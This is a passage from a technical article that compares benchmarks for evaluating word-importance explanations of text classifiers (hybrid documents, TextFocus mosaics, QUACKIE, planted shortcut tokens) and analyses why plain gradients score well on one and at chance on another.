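| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

LIMSSE, the variant of LIME that keeps short runs of consecutive words, did best on both kinds of hybrid document, but its success depends on the task. In another test, the classifier read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the explanation had to pick out the subject. When the prediction was right, LIMSSE with numerical scores found the subject 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Choosing the word before the verb worked 66% to 67%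 of the time. LIMSSE uses runs of at most six words, so it can't detect a link between words further apart.

The hybrid test assumes that the strongest evidence for a class is usually in a text with that label. This can fail because each sentence inherits the label of its whole text. The example review is negative, so its sentence "The cast is excellent" would count as negative. If that sentence ended up in a hybrid document that the classifier labelled positive, an explanation that correctly highlighted "excellent" would be scored as a miss.

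Poerner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise against taking the absolute scores too literally, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is reasonable for large differences. But the errors may not affect all methods equally, since a more faithful method is more likely to find "excellent" and lose the point. A gap of one or two percentage points, such as the one between DeepLift and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

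### "Kolstad" and the human annotator

The 188 human-marked posts come from Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark. They are about medicine and electronics, and each has one list of relevant words. Poerner and colleagues used the 73% to 80% of posts that their classifiers labelled correctly.

The surname "Kolstad" shows why they prefer hybrid documents. It appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of electronics. In a post by Joel Kolstad, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation highlighted the name as evidence for that topic. The annotator had not marked it, since a surname has nothing to do with electronics. A method that ranked "Kolstad" first would get a miss against the human marks, but a hit in a hybrid document if the name came from an electronics post.

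The hybrid test has its own weakness, because it counts any word in the right sentence as a hit. On newsgroup hybrids, LIMSSE scored 0.80 using only labels and 0.86 using numerical scores. The gap was much larger on human-marked words, where it scored 0.54 with labels and 0.82 with numerical scores. With only labels, LIMSSE may often have picked the wrong word in the right sentence.

Poerner and colleagues suspect a similar problem with cell decomposition, which measures how much each word adds to the network's memory. On two networks that read five words at a time, it scored 0.79 and 0.80 on newsgroup hybrids but only 0.36 and 0.51 on human-marked words. They think it often credits the wrong word among the five. The hybrid test would seldom detect this, because neighbouring words are usually in the same sentence. Such errors matter less for sentence-level explanations, which only have to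 find the right sentence.

### Textual mosaics

A hit depends on a single word, so the hybrid test ignores the other scores. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) uses every score. It builds "textual mosaics", in which half the sentences belong to a target class and half to other classes, in random order. It only includes sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own, so each one is likely to contain evidence the classifier recognises.

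Positive scores should fall in the target sentences and negative scores in the others. For each sentence i, let P_i be the sum of its positive token scores and N_i the sum of its negative token scores with the minus signs removed, both divided by the number of tokens in the sentence. The measure is then:

TextFocus = (Σ P_i in target sentences + Σ N_i in other sentences) / Σ (P_i + N_i) in all sentences

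A perfect explanation gets 1, and random scores get about 0.5 on average. The published formula leaves the minus signs in, but this must be a mistake, because correct positive and negative scores would then cancel out.

Suppose a mosaic consists of "Avoid it" and "The cast is excellent", and the target class is "negative". A method gives "avoid" 0.30 and "it" −0.02. In the second sentence, it gives "the" 0.04, "excellent" −0.20, and "cast" and "is" zero.

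| Sentence | P | N |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid it." (target) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "The cast is excellent." | 0.01 | 0.05 |

TextFocus is (0.15 + 0.05) / 0.22, or 0.91. Dividing by sentence length stops long sentences from dominating the result, although here it also gives "avoid" twice the weight it would have in a four-word sentence.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for short extracts from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and tweets expressing one of six emotions. Each mosaic had four sentences or tweets, except for IMDB, where it had two reviews because of the classifier's length limit. The table shows the average scores.

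| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Plain gradient | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| DeepLift | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients had a clear lead only on the tweets. Mariotti and colleagues chose the method's reference input, a row of unknown-word tokens, because it gave the best TextFocus scores, so the small lead of 0.016 on SST-2 may not reflect a real advantage.

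The chance-level results for DeepLift and Gradient SHAP are surprising. DeepLift was among the best methods on hybrid documents, but those results came from older networks, and its rules may not suit the attention layers in DistilBERT. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a reference input and slightly noisy copies of the text. Integrated Gradients works in a similar way, so one would expect similar results. The added noise, the different reference input (mask tokens) or a problem in the implementation could explain the difference.

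Several checks support the measure. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.51 on SST-2 with an untrained classifier and 0.91 with the trained one. When the researchers repeated the same sentence several times in a mosaic, its tokens kept much the same ranking in every position. Changing the order of different sentences also made no significant difference.

The remaining weakness is that a sentence's content may not match its label. A correctly classified positive review can still contain complaints, and an explanation that highlights them will score lower. This is most likely on IMDB, where each "sentence" is a whole review, and may be why Integrated Gradients scored lowest there. A mislabelled text can also contain no evidence for its class, but keeping only correctly classified texts should remove many of these.

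### QUACKIE: finding the sentence with the answer

Hybrid documents and mosaics are artificial texts. Rychener and colleagues avoid such texts in QUACKIE by using SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage. For a fixed question, the classifier predicts whether the passage contains the answer. If it correctly predicts that it does, the explanation should rank first the sentence with the answer, whose location SQuAD already records.

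The ground truth is the whole sentence because the classifier may use words other than the answer. For example, in "The capital of France is Paris", the words "the capital of France is" are enough to show that the passage answers the question.

The benchmark has two classifiers. One, a RoBERTa model, predicts directly whether there is an answer. The other, an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT), searches for the answer itself, and Rychener and colleagues convert its output into a probability that an answer exists. The passages average 5.3 sentences. For methods that return one top sentence, the main score, intersection over union, is the percentage of passages in which that sentence is correct. Rychener and colleagues later added their own sentence-deletion method, GUTEK.

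| Method | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, 10 samples | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Saliency, sum of token scores | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| Saliency, highest token score | 66.3% | 80.8% |
| SmoothGrad, sum | 61.0% | 91.3% |
| Integrated Gradients, sum | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| LIME, 100 samples, sum | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| SHAP, 100 samples, sum | 54.9% | 65.9% |
| LIME, 10 samples, sum | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| Random | 24.6% | 25.4% |

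SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several slightly noisy copies of the text. It made almost no difference with ALBERT and did worse than the plain gradient with RoBERTa. GUTEK was clearly best on RoBERTa, but on ALBERT it was level with Saliency and SmoothGrad. Saliency takes much less computation than GUTEK because it needs only one gradient per text.

LIME's scores understate what it can do because it was run with only 100 samples per text instead of its default 5,000. Even with 100, explaining one classifier on SQuAD took about ten hours, and Rychener and colleagues estimated that the full benchmark would take almost 200 days at the default setting. Going from 10 samples to 100 raised LIME's score by 20 points on RoBERTa and 31 on ALBERT, so more samples would probably have raised it further. But on a random subset of passages, LIME with 1,000 samples still scored lower than GUTEK,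 which used a hundredth as many.

QUACKIE also measures how far the answer sentence's score stands out from the others, but this measure is of little use. On RoBERTa, random scores got 37.7, Saliency 37.3 and GUTEK 39.5. The formula squares the difference, so an unusually low score for the answer sentence counts as much as an unusually high one.

### Does the classifier need the answer sentence?

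QUACKIE assumes that the sentence containing the answer is the most important one. Rychener and colleagues cite an analysis of the original SQuAD, in which a single sentence was enough to find the answer in 86.4% of cases. They also tested the assumption by deleting text, and the table shows the resulting average fall in the probability that the passage contains an answer.

| Text deleted | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
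|---|---|---|
| The answer sentence | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Everything else | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The answer sentence alone is nearly always enough for the classifier to predict an answer, but it is less clear that the classifier needs it. RoBERTa's probabilities are almost always close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 when the answer sentence is removed implies that it still predicted an answer in roughly 38% of passages. Another sentence may have contained the same information or just resembled the question. If the classifier had relied on that sentence all along, a faithful explanation could rank it first and get no credit.

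This check also favours GUTEK, which scores sentences by deleting them. When a benchmark's ground truth passes a sentence-deletion test, deleting the right sentence usually has a large effect, which is what GUTEK measures. The comparison isn't circular, because the location of the answer comes from SQuAD and not from the deletion test. Still, GUTEK's lead over LIME would be more convincing on a benchmark whose ground truth had been verified another way.

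GUTEK needs more samples when texts are longer. On Reddit posts, which average 8.8 sentences, its score with RoBERTa rose from 71.6% with ten samples to 80.6% with 100. Saliency scored 57.6% on the same posts and random choice 16.5%.

### Planted shortcuts

A more reliable way to know what a classifier uses is to teach it a rule. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to ordinary texts and let the tokens decide the label. They used three kinds of rule:

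- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a particular third token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

Real classifiers learn similar rules. Earlier studies found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the rest of the phrase, so a realistic test needs rules that involve more than one token.

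For each rule, the researchers added texts that followed it to SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, making each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the token alone would not indicate the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On new texts with planted tokens, the BERT and LSTM classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, as expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

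The explanation methods then had to find the planted tokens. The score is precision, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the rule, where k is 1 for single tokens and 2 for the other rules. The table shows precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Where the researchers tried several settings, it shows one of the better ones.

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB |
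|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.81 |
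| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

On BERT, the plain gradient with the L2 norm found the planted tokens almost every time. On the LSTM, it was just as good with single tokens but usually found only one token when a rule had two. Gradient times input was perfect with single tokens on the LSTM but poor on BERT. A benchmark with only one classifier, or only the simplest rule, would have given a misleading ranking.

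The results also depended on each method's settings. With BERT and an ordered pair on SST-2, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.71 when the reference input was a row of mask tokens and 0.14 when it was padding. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 hardly helped. For LIME, replacing words with an unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with mask tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the classifiers' training on the task included unknown-word tokens but not mask tokens. Each classifier was trained only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

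The accuracy check makes this the strongest evidence of the four about what the classifier uses. It shows that the planted tokens decide the label, but not that both tokens in a pair matter equally. If the LSTM relied much more on one of them, an explanation that ranked the other far down could be faithful and still score only 0.50. The rest of the text may also affect the class score without changing the label. To test this, the researchers planted tokens that contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

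The larger limitation is that planted tokens are unusually strong, isolated clues. A method that finds "#0" may do less well when ten ordinary phrases each contribute a little. More recent work covers a wider range of known behaviours. For example, *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) is a benchmark of models in which features interact, cancel each other out or cause sudden jumps in the output.

### Why plain gradients do well in QUACKIE and badly in TextFocus

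Plain gradients found the right sentence for 91.1% of passages with one of the QUACKIE classifiers, but did no better than chance in TextFocus. The two benchmarks differ in how they turn gradients into token scores, how they combine those scores for each sentence, whether they adjust for sentence length, and whether the text contains opposing evidence.

The first step, turning gradients into token scores, has the clearest effect. Mariotti and colleagues took the mean of each token's gradient to keep the sign. Bastings and colleagues compared the mean with the L2 norm using the same BERT classifiers, texts and gradients, so any difference in precision must come from this step. With single tokens on SST-2, precision was 0.41 for the mean and 0.99 for the L2 norm.

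The mean seems to get the size of a token's influence right but to get its sign wrong about half the time. On SST-2, where texts average 20 tokens, it ranked the planted token first in 41% of texts, and the token's average rank was 12. The average would be almost the same if the token came last in the other 59% (0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 20 = 12.2). IMDB shows the same pattern, with the planted token first in 41% of reviews and an average rank of 132.

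BERT's design probably explains this. Before their first attention layer, BERT and DistilBERT normalise each token's embedding, which includes subtracting the average of its numbers. Adding the same amount to every number in the embedding therefore does not change the output. The mean gradient measures the effect of this kind of change, so if a researcher calculates it before the normalisation, it should be zero apart from rounding errors. These errors tend to be larger for tokens with larger gradients, but their signs are arbitrary. About half of each sentence's total would therefore be positive and half negative, which gives a TextFocus score of 0.5 however accurate the sizes are.

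QUACKIE probably ignored the gradient's sign. Rychener and colleagues write that they summed the gradient over all dimensions, without mentioning absolute values. But a signed sum would rank tokens in the same order as the mean, and RoBERTa and ALBERT also normalise their embeddings, so 91.1% would be very hard to explain. They also call SmoothGrad "NoiseTunnel", its name in Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods whose Saliency function returns absolute values by default. Summing those values gives the L1 norm, which did as well as the L2 norm for BERT in the shortcut tests.

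Ignoring the sign works in QUACKIE because usually only one sentence contains the answer and the others are fairly neutral. In a mosaic, half the sentences are evidence against the target class, and an unsigned method doesn't distinguish them from evidence for it. Without signs, the scores in the two-sentence example above give a TextFocus of 0.16 / 0.22 = 0.73 when the target is "negative" and 0.06 / 0.22 = 0.27 when it is "positive", for an average of 0.5.

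With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients have the same size and opposite signs. An unsigned method that explains these probabilities therefore gives identical scores for both classes, and its two TextFocus results always add up to 1. Mariotti and colleagues scored each mosaic for every target class, so using the L2 norm instead of the mean would not have helped on SST-2 or IMDB. It might have helped on the tweets, which have six classes.

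The results on hybrid documents fit this explanation. The L2 norm did no better than random on Yelp, where praise and complaints oppose each other, but scored 0.46 on newsgroups, where random choice got 0.21. A sentence about medicine may barely lower the score for electronics. But the two collections differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the shortcut tests.

Sentence length is a less likely cause. Unlike QUACKIE, TextFocus divides each sentence's score by its length. Without that adjustment, adding up unsigned scores favours long sentences, which may also be more likely to contain an answer. This could have raised Saliency's score in QUACKIE, but the published results don't show by how much, since they don't include a baseline that always picks the longest sentence. Dividing by length can't explain the failure in TextFocus, because Integrated Gradients and LIME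 scored above 0.8 with the same adjustment.

Adding up the token scores in a sentence also plays only a small part. Rychener and colleagues think it averages out some of the noise in the gradients, and it raised Saliency's scores by 8 to 10 points over taking the highest token score. But even with the highest token score, Saliency found the right sentence 66.3% and 80.8% of the time, far above the random rate of 25%.

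Gradient times input should in principle combine the advantages of both approaches, because it keeps the sign and measures something more meaningful than the mean. It did so on the older networks, scoring 0.83 on the Yelp hybrids, but it was at chance in TextFocus and poor at finding planted tokens on BERT. Normalisation may again be the reason. Gradient times input estimates the effect of making all the numbers in an embedding smaller, and normalisation removes much of that effect because it also rescales each embedding.

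The published results therefore isolate the effect of converting gradients to token scores and, to some extent, of adding up tokens. They can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from opposing evidence, because QUACKIE and TextFocus also use different classifiers and tasks. Running QUACKIE with the signed mean, and TextFocus with the L2 norm on the six emotions, would help answer that question.
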